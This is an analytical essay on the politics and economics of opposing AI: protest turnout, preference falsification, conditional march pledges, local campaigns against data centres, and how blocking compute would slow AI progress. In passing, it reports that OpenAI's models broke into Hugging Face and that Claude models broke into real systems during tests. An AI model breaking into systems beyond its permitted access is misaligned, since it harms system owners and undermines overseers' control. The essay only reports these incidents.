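Free riding would explain this, since one more student matters less to a march that will be big anyway. Cantoni and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The students thought larger marches were more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, so news of a big turnout may have frightened some of them. Attending a small march is also better proof of commitment than attending a large one. The students who marched after learning that the turnout would be low had friends with more extreme political views than other marchers did.

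Only 3% of the students marched, about 40 people, so the finding rests on a small number of decisions. The march was also a regular event in a city that still tolerated protest. Cantoni and colleagues think the usual assumption may hold better in a one-off protest that ends with the fall of a dictator or the crushing of the movement. Protests against AI in Britain and the United States are legal and recurring, as Hong Kong's were, but they are tiny by comparison. Perhaps people want company while a movement is small and start to free ride once it looks likely to succeed without them. If so, announcing a good turnout helps campaigners against AI for now, but may stop helping as their movement grows.

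In a later experiment, reported in *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. Attending it made them more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. The popular argument about AI, by contrast, assumes that action follows from belief.

### Hidden opinions and common knowledge

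People can see how many others are protesting, but they can't always tell what others think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's wishes because of how others might react. He used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many people who privately despised their governments had supported them in public, so nobody could tell how many would join a revolt once it became safe.

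Coxon described something similar at the AI companies. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Colleagues then began to speak up. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate". This fits Kuran's view that each person who speaks out makes it easier for the next. Acting in a group also offers protection. An employee who joined the more than 1,200 signatories of July's petition (Fortune, *More than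 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) was much less exposed than one who resigned alone. But fear of extinction was never much of a secret in AI research, where people had been publishing their estimates of the risk for years.

Some campaigners similarly think that most members of the public already worry about AI but do not realise they are the majority, so the task is less to persuade people than to show them how many agree. Polls support the claim that most people worry. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in the Future of Life Institute's own polling, 64% agreed with its call for a conditional ban on superintelligence and only 5% favoured the status quo. Testing whether people realise they are the majority would require a different poll that asked them to guess what others think.

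The Hong Kong students had to guess how many others planned to march. Their average guess, 15.8%, was nearly right, but it averaged out large errors in both directions. Seven in ten guessed too low, at around 8% on average, while the rest guessed around 36%. If Americans misjudge each other on AI in the same way, most people who worry about it underestimate how many others do. However, telling the Hong Kong students the true figure did not make them march. Telling Americans the truth about public opinion would also mean telling them that in early 2025 more than half worried about AI only a little or not at all.

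The political scientist Michael Chwe has pointed out that people can still fail to act when each knows that the others agree. Suppose Ann and Ben will each march only if the other does. A pollster tells Ann privately that Ben is willing, and tells Ben privately that Ann is. But Ann does not know whether Ben has heard about her. If he hasn't, he will stay at home, and she would march alone. Ben has the same doubt about her, so neither goes. If the pollster tells them both in the same room, the doubt disappears, because the information is now common knowledge. Chwe used this idea to explain public ceremonies, and also why companies pay so much to advertise during the Super Bowl, when viewers know that millions of others are watching.

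A large march does this well, unlike a poll that people read separately on their phones. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal to join a march on 11 July 2026, makes a related argument to people who worry about their reputations. If they all stay at home, nobody will be left to say in public what they believe in private.

### Promises that depend on other people's promises

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only if enough others make the same promise. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has one for a *March to Stop Superintelligence*. Visitors can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence if 100,000 people make the same pledge. The organisers would then set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. If they never reach 100,000, they will put their efforts into other strategies.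 They say large marches can be very powerful, while small ones can send the wrong message.

A pledge of this sort would solve the problem of Granovetter's second crowd, because the gap at threshold 1 would no longer matter. If the pledge took effect at 100 signatures, everyone in the square could sign, since nobody there needs more than 99 companions and nobody would have to act first. A public count would also make the number of signatures common knowledge.

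The 100,000-person condition does much less to prevent free riding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, tells supporters that the condition lets them be sure their presence will count, but it only guarantees that they will have company. Someone who would prefer that 100,000 other people march can still decline to sign, and if the total passes 100,000 without her, nobody will notice her absence.

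The pledge has attracted few people so far. Raemon, who designed the page, gave an early count of 711 in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* and hoped to pass 1,000, which seemed the lowest number at which a visitor might think the march could happen and so sign too. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had signed, about 1% of the target, and 1,896 had asked only for news. These counts predate the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, after which *Open Thread 451* urged its readers to sign.

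Commenters on Raemon's post disagree about whether 100,000 is the right number of marchers. One would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. Another would start with 10,000, and cites the Moscow election protests of 2011, where a first rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people showed others that it was fine to attend and the second was about twice as big. Raemon replies that the Moscow protests began at a much larger scale, and that finding 10,000 marchers would take about as much work as finding 100,000. Supporters may also have the energy for only one trip. A third commenter notes that Greta Thunberg's school strike for the climate began with one 15-year-old. The experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues gives some support to starting small, since students who had been to one protest were more likely to go to another.

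Some people who pledge to march might not turn up. They sign without knowing the date, and one commenter could not have made it to Washington on more than half the days of the year, even with a month's warning. In Hong Kong, 17% of students planned to march a week before the event and 3% did. At that rate, 100,000 pledges would produce about 18,000 marchers. That may be too pessimistic, because the Hong Kong figure included students who were merely more likely than not to go, and because a well-known bookseller who was due to lead the march withdrew that morning over a threat to his safety. However, some pledgers would have to travel much farther than Hong Kong's students did, which could reduce turnout.

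A demand can also be easier to support when it is conditional. The writer Robin Sloan joined a march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026 because it asked the head of each major AI company to promise to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admires the elegance of this demand and says he would have stayed away from a march about AI being bad in general.

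Other organisers have fixed a date. Irreplaceable, the group that launched December's campaign for a freeze, had already called a national walkout for 20 October. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March among the partners. Working through such groups eases Olson's problem, because their members already know each other and are used to turning up. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports that organisers expected people to walk out at more than 50 places, and that students in Florida worried mainly about surveillance and jobs. In Colorado, the concerns included cheating, the climate and data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.

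So people can act together without sharing a belief about extinction, though the students who walked out over surveillance might stop protesting if a privacy law passed.

### Committed minorities

Campaigners sometimes take comfort from the idea that a movement can succeed with a minority, if it is large enough and does not give up. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this idea in the laboratory. Earlier theories had put the necessary share between 10% and 40%.

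The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members of a group at random, showed each pair a photograph of a face and asked both to type a name for it. They paid people whose names matched and fined those whose names didn't. Before long, everyone in each group was using the same name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

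In the five groups where the confederates made up less than 25%, they failed, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% or more, most of the others adopted it, with final shares between 72% and 100%. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the one that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

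Centola and colleagues say plainly that 25% is not a universal figure, and the experiment differs from politics in ways that favour the minority. The participants did not care what they called the face. They were paid to agree with whomever they met next, so once enough people used the new name, switching to it made them money. No company stood to lose billions of dollars if the name changed. A quarter of American adults would also be more than 60 million people, all of them as stubborn as the confederates. (A more modest figure, the 3.5% of the population that is supposed to be enough for a protest movement, comes from research on political campaigns against governments.)

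The experiment is more relevant to changes in what people feel able to say. Convention determines whether it is respectable to say at work, or in the Senate, that AI might kill everyone, and people follow the convention partly because others do. Conventions can change quickly after a long period in which nothing seems to happen. Damon Centola said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a minority of 24% sees very little effect, which can dishearten people who are close to success without knowing it. A minority of 5% would also see little effect, so campaigners cannot tell from a lack of progress whether they should keep going.

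### The Coxon episode

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". His post passed 115 million views, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. More senior people had given similar warnings to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with those of Jan Leike, whose resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma, whose resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

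The obvious explanation is that the public was ready to listen. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the danger, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having one nearby, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that in the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Sharma's case fits this explanation less well, because polls were already turning against data centres when he wrote in February, though that was five months before the Hugging Face break-in.

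Coxon was also hard to dismiss as a salesman. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. He was blunter than Leike, whose post Lichtenberg calls nearly identical. Coxon told his readers that they might be dead by the end of the decade, while Leike criticized how a company was run, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days, some of the people best placed to contradict Coxon had agreed with him.

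Lichtenberg's less flattering explanation is a cascade. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. In an information cascade, people have good reason to copy one another. Suppose people decide in turn whether a warning is credible. Each has a private hunch that is right two times in three, and can see what everyone earlier decided. If the first two endorse the warning, the third should too, even if her own hunch is against it, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a million endorsements contain no more evidence than the first two did. If the warning is false, there is a one in nine chance that the first two people both get it wrong and everyone else follows them.

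These explanations are compatible, as Lichtenberg says, since a cascade starts more easily in an audience that is already worried. In Granovetter's model, a small change in people's thresholds can turn a protest of one into a protest of 100, so Coxon could reach a hundred times as many people as Sharma without the public being a hundred times more worried in September than in February. Luck probably played a part too. Sharma might have reached as many people with an early share by the right account or a quirk of X's algorithm. One episode is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed, and it would be unwise to expect the next resignation to reach as many people.

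None of this bears on whether Coxon was right. The view count includes people who thought he was a crank, and cascades spread true and false warnings equally readily. Hubinger's reply is better evidence than the view count, because he works on the problem. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. These estimates are not independent, since the two men belong to the same small profession and have read much of the same research. Coxon was worried about where the industry was heading, but he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals.

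The post's reach did matter politically, because anyone who saw it could also see how many others had seen it. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Politicians who might have sounded eccentric saying such things a month earlier now knew that their audience had heard the same warning.

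Protests have grown much more slowly. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. About 300 people joined the march there in February 2026, where PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, predicted that it would look tiny compared with what came next. In November, two months after Coxon's post, the group marched through London again. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put the turnout in the hundreds.

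## The campaign against data centres

Protests against AI itself are still small, but the campaign against data centres is large. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). No other campaign against the AI industry has involved as many people or stopped as much planned construction. It is the closest there has been to a real test of whether the public could shut AI down, although most participants are not trying to do that.

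### How a project can fail

A developer usually looks first for a large site near high-voltage power lines and says little in public until it has secured the land, so the first difficulty for residents is finding out in time. In Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, residents heard about a $3 billion AI campus only about three weeks before construction began in September 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026).

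Many sites are farmland, so the developer has to ask the local council to rezone them. Residents have the most influence at this point, because the council has wide discretion and holds public hearings, and its members can lose their seats over a few hundred votes. In some places residents can also vote on the zoning directly. In November voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres, each by about 80%, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports. Residents have much less influence if the land already has suitable zoning, because the developer can often build "by right", which means that the council has to approve any plan that meets its published rules.

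The project also needs electricity, cooling water and often a permit for generators. Utilities and state agencies decide whether to grant these. Residents can do little more than object at hearings, but a governor can hold up many projects at once by telling an agency to stop issuing permits.

Voters can still remove officials who approve a project. The city commission in Piqua, Ohio, approved a Meta data centre in November 2025. A year later, residents voted two to one to ban data centres from the city and removed three commissioners, including the mayor.

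Either side can go to court, but developers can usually afford to litigate for longer. When Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no power over zoning. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer later dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). In North Carolina, another company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data centre because Chatham County had confirmed that the zoning allowed it. The company argues that this gave it a vested right, which a later moratorium cannot take away. Vested rights protect many well-advanced projects.

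Some developers give up on projects that communities oppose. Relae, which tracks data centre projects, counted 16 that community opposition stopped in the United States between July and September 2026. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments formally refused seven of them and ended four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Waiting is expensive for developers because they have to pay for land they cannot use and may lose their tenant to a site that is ready sooner.

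### Zeewolde and Saline

Meta wanted to build the largest data centre in the Netherlands on 166 hectares of farmland at Zeewolde, a town of about 23,000 people. The council approved the new zoning plan in December 2021, but Leefbaar Zeewolde, a party that opposed the project, came first in the local elections of March 2022. The central government owned part of the site, and the Dutch Senate asked it not to sell for the time being. Meta suspended the project that month and abandoned it in July.

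Local officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to reject a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. Fortune (2026) valued the project at $16 billion. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, a July 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, reports that the developers then sued the township of 3,000 people, which forced a settlement under which the project went ahead. Work on the first building began in May 2026, on the second in June and on the third in October, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which draws on satellite images.

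Money alone does not explain the difference, because Meta had plenty of it too. Meta could not build at Zeewolde without land that the Dutch state was free to keep. In Saline, a developer could challenge the township's refusal in court, and a township of 3,000 people is badly placed to fight a long case over a $16 billion project.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

News reports often give the total value of data centres that opposition has "blocked or delayed", which combines projects that will never be built with projects that will open late. Many of these figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, gives separate figures of $18 billion for blocked projects and $46 billion for delayed ones, over about two years ending in early 2025. Blocked projects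 therefore made up only 28% of the headline figure.

Later figures combine the two, and put the 2025 total at 48 projects worth $156 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next quarter. A few very large proposals can dominate these totals. Data Center Watch (2025) counted $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025 alone, nearly two-thirds of that year's total.

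The data service Heatmap Pro counts only projects that developers cancelled after local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the projects cancelled in the first nine months of 2026 were worth at least $260 billion, about half of it in the last three months. Relae's estimate for those three months was $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's. The two evidently disagree about which projects to include or what they were worth, and Heatmap says only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Both show an increase, with Relae's count of stopped projects rising from seven to 16 in a year.

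The number of opposition groups has also grown. Data Center Watch's first report found at least 142 groups in 24 states. There were 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

### Moratoria and ballot measures

A moratorium lets a council stop new projects without judging each one. The council usually stops accepting applications for a few months while it writes new rules. In *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, Chang (2026) reports that local governments adopted more than 300 moratoria and bans between 2023 and the end of June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026. Other counts are far lower. Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026) reports that in August the National League of Cities listed 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted a moratorium or ban, only three of them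 with permanent bans. But the League doesn't claim that its list is complete, and nearly 40 local governments in Georgia alone have approved a moratorium.

New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium on data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. Maine's legislature had passed a bill for one that spring, but the governor vetoed it. New York's order bars the Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing discretionary environmental permits to data centres that could use 50 megawatts or more until a state agency has studied the effects of data centres on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. A press release described this as a pause of up to one year, but the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) points out that the order itself sets no deadline for the study.

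The order is only a partial moratorium. It exempts applications that the department had already declared complete, and data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. It also doesn't affect local permits, so a developer that needs no state environmental permit can proceed, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). In June the legislature had passed a stricter bill, which would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres. As of 2 December the bill had not yet reached Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

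New York was also never a main site for the largest data centres. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the order will delay 0.8 gigawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). That is about 2% of the 38 gigawatts the firm expects to open across the country in 2027.

Texas matters far more to the industry. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told regulators to stop approving new data centres until they had completed an audit, which should finish in December. The main grid operator replied that it could only refuse connections to centres requesting at least 75 megawatts, which left out smaller ones and those with their own power plants. In September Abbott extended the pause to all state permits (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).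 But two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, identified 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after he ordered a moratorium (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). Hochul and Abbott both acted without their legislatures and can end their pauses the same way. Cleanview counts nine states where a governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity.

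November's ballot measures were less drastic than some headlines implied. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that voters banned construction or halted all planned facilities everywhere except Harwood, but The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts six or more outright bans. The most common measure was a limit on power demand, typically 25 megawatts, and some measures were pauses of as little as 180 days. For frontier AI, however, a 25-megawatt limit is effectively a ban, since the building that went up at Saline in October will need 461 megawatts.

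The margins were large. All 18 Ohio communities with a measure voted for limits, with support reaching 87% in Perry and 79% in Sunbury, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). One campaign group says that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 nationwide. If that is even roughly right, the industry gained very little from its spending in these votes.

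### Which projects survive

Schneier and Sanders tentatively suggest that opponents do best against early, speculative proposals that would probably never have gone ahead, while advanced, well-funded projects have the resources to overcome opposition. Their only evidence is the case of Saline, but better evidence has since appeared.

SemiAnalysis compared every moratorium it could find with the records of thousands of projects. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centres lay in areas with a moratorium, but the firm expected delays to just three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. Michigan's 45 moratoria affected almost nothing. One Google campus there already had suitable zoning. In Texas, Brownsville's moratorium did not apply to SpaceX's site because the city had removed the site from its limits. Most moratoria cover only new applications, and more than half of the capacity due in 2027 was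 already under construction. In Ohio, WVXU expects projects with permits to go ahead largely as planned despite the votes. In Harwood, the one place where the industry won, the campus had been under construction for more than a year before residents voted.

The figure of three projects counts only those that moratoria delayed. It leaves out the Texas pause and projects that a council refused or a developer abandoned. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation, which suggests that opposition has some effect.

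The campaign's record would be less impressive if many of those projects had no tenant or power supply and would have failed anyway. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar projects that nobody opposed. Delays do have other causes. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the firm Sightline Climate expected trouble for 30% to 50% of the 140 data centres due to open that year. The firm blamed power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition.

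A project that fails in one place may also reappear in another, which economists call leakage. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* reports that more than 30 local governments in North Carolina have adopted moratoria since February, and that two Republican legislators there warn that if the state doesn't build data centres, someone else will. The legislators want the data centres, so they have a reason to say this. But Archie Hall of The Economist, who visited Michigan and Ohio, also guesses that opposition affects where companies build more than whether they build.

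Construction has hardly slowed so far. Cleanview found that developers started work on 8.4 gigawatts between July and September, 28% less than in the previous quarter, but October was the second-biggest month on record. Schneier and Sanders are probably right about projects that already have permits, tenants and money. But they may underestimate the effect on earlier-stage projects, which could take a year or two to show up in construction figures.

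### Why people object

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) found that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their area (48% strongly), while 27% favoured it. Fewer, 53%, opposed a nuclear power plant. Most Republicans (63%) and most Democrats (75%) opposed a local data centre. Opposition has grown quickly. In an August 2026 Heatmap poll, 75% said they would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas a year earlier Americans had been roughly evenly split.

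Few of these people are speaking from experience. Only 8% of Americans live near a data centre, according to a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, reported in Fortune (2026). About half of Americans worried about the local environment, but more cited household costs.

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the strain on resources, with 18% citing water and 18% electricity. Others mentioned noise, traffic, property values and higher bills, according to Particle.news' *Gallup Finds Broad Opposition to Local AI Data Centers*. Negative views of AI ranked lower. The Verge Today's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026) doesn't mention extinction among the main reasons.

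Many people object to how the decision was made as much as to the data centre itself. In Harwood, the software developer Michael Swartz helped draft a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects. Its supporters said they were concerned about the process, not the data centre. "People deserve a say in projects of this scope," his wife Amanda told Fortune. Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she doesn't oppose AI.

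### What this says about fear of extinction

So few opponents mention extinction that their success is evidence that large numbers of Americans can organise against the AI industry, and win, without believing in that danger. It is not evidence that the belief makes people act. The third of the five premises, that willing people act together, seems easier to satisfy in a town than in a country.

Olson's theory explains why. Suppose a woman who earns $30 an hour expects a data centre to take $20,000 off the value of her house, and has a one-in-200 chance of tipping the council's decision. Attending a three-hour meeting would take $90 worth of her time and save her $100 on average. An evening working for a national movement against superintelligence might be worth ten cents to her. Those odds are plausible in a small town. Swartz's group needed 40 signatures to get its measure on the ballot,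 collected 91 in three days, and lost a vote in which only 430 people took part.

People who complain about a data centre's water use may really be worried about AI. Schneier and Sanders suggest that, for some people, opposing a data centre may feel like the only tangible way to express that worry. The comparison with nuclear power also suggests that the opposition isn't only about ordinary nuisance.

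Residents who fear extinction from superintelligence also have legal reasons to talk about the water supply instead. In Imperial, California, where demonstrators protested against data centres on 18 July 2026, the developer of what would be the state's largest is challenging a county moratorium. The developer argues that an emergency moratorium requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and that community opposition does not qualify. On 28 July, a court pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm it was trying to prevent.

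But the people Gallup surveyed did not need to convince a judge, and they also mostly named resources. The timing also counts against a hidden fear of extinction. Opposition had already reached 71% in March, four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and six months before Coxon resigned, so neither event can explain it. The British trial is further evidence against a hidden fear, because environmental harm moved people far more than extinction did. A survey could test the idea directly by describing the same building to everyone, telling half that it was for AI and half that it was for banking records.

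Companies have begun to meet the stated objections without scaling back AI. OpenAI and Microsoft have pledged to cover the energy costs of their data centres, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google have announced ways to use much less water. In Kansas, voters banned "high-impact" data centres for ten years, but the ban covers only those that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so a developer could avoid it with a different cooling system. St. Louis secured about $15 million in community benefits in exchange for supporting a project. Many moratoria similarly end when a council replaces them with permanent rules on noise, water and distance from homes.

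These concessions may not work everywhere. People who feel that officials went behind their backs may not forgive them just because the cooling system is better, and nearly half of Americans were strongly opposed before most of the offers were made. If a town rejected a project that offered lower electricity bills, used hardly any water and had involved residents from the start, that would be stronger evidence that people fear AI itself.

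## What stopping construction would do to AI development

If campaigners stopped every new data centre tomorrow, AI would still improve, because existing centres would keep running and researchers would keep finding better ways to use them. But it would improve more slowly, and how much a halt would matter to someone who fears extinction depends on the size of that slowdown.

### Where the compute goes

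The most familiar use of compute is the long training run that produces a new model, but researchers also run many experiments to find out which changes to their methods work. These experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Small experiments often aren't enough, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one.

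Companies also need compute for inference, which means running finished models for customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and about $2.7 billion on inference, judging by press reports that Epoch AI collected.

During 2026, AI agents also began to do a good deal of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 working days from agents for every day they worked themselves. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at customer prices. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A company could once expand its research labour without a data centre, but part of that labour now runs on the same chips as everything else.

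### Growth in compute and in algorithms

AI improves because developers use more compute and get more out of each unit through better algorithms and training data. Researchers multiply the two to get what they call effective compute. If a company has three times as much compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown ninefold.

The growth of compute is fairly easy to measure. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. Spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

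Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of roughly three to four a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that published estimates, including their margins of error, range from a factor of 1.1 to 300 a year. His own best guess is ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms.

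MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, that the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This rate affects how soon smaller developers can copy a frontier model, but the frontier itself may move more slowly, because some of these savings come from training small models on the output of large ones.

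### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and would normally have 300 a year later. If campaigners block a fifth of the 200 units it planned to add, it adds 160 and ends the year with 260. Its compute has grown 2.6 times instead of three. Growth of this kind compounds, so the right comparison is between logarithms:

log 2.6 / log 3 = 0.87

Compute therefore grows 13% more slowly, and takes almost 14 months to triple instead of 12.

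Overall AI progress would slow by less than 13% if algorithms kept improving as before. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold under three assumptions about algorithms. The thousandfold target is only illustrative because nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence would need.

| Improvement in algorithms | No restriction | A fifth of new capacity blocked | No new capacity |
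|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year, regardless of compute | 3.1 years | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times a year, regardless of compute | 2.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 3 times a year, slowing in proportion to compute | 3.1 years | 3.6 years | stalls |

Blocking a fifth of new capacity would delay AI development by only one to six months across the rows of the table, and it would take a far more successful campaign than the current one. A complete freeze would have a much larger effect, ranging from a one-year delay to a near standstill, depending on how algorithms develop.

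The delay also depends on when the freeze starts. In the first row, a freeze that starts now delays the target by just over three years. If it starts two years from now, effective compute will already have grown 81-fold, and the delay shrinks to about 14 months.

### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of software task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how slower growth in compute would affect them. Becker works at METR.

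They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute available for experiments. They also allow for ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, each percentage gain in efficiency would then take longer than the last, so a steady rate of improvement requires ever more compute. Once this process settles down, the relationship is simple:

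growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. The table's last row uses this assumption, with algorithms still improving during a freeze, but more and more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory by comparing larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the theory predicts. The researchers call this consistent with the theory but not decisive, because they tested only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

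They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028 for commercial reasons. In that projection, an AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. These dates are less certain than the basic relationship, partly because researchers disagree about how to calculate time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises METR's method and fits different statistical models to its data.

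The model's main weakness is that it leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them, halving the growth of compute slowed progress by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute had been tripling each year, their figures imply that a complete freeze would eventually slow progress to about a sixth of its old speed, and the remaining progress would come from growing research teams.

Ho describes another reason to think that algorithms need compute, which is that some improvements help more when a developer has more compute. In one set of experiments, replacing an older design called an LSTM with a modern transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the gain would exceed 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this figure relies on a very long extrapolation.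 Much of the progress that seems to come from new algorithms may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without that growth.

However, models could still improve during a freeze. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Companies could keep improving their data, and AI agents could make up for some of the missing compute by choosing experiments more carefully.

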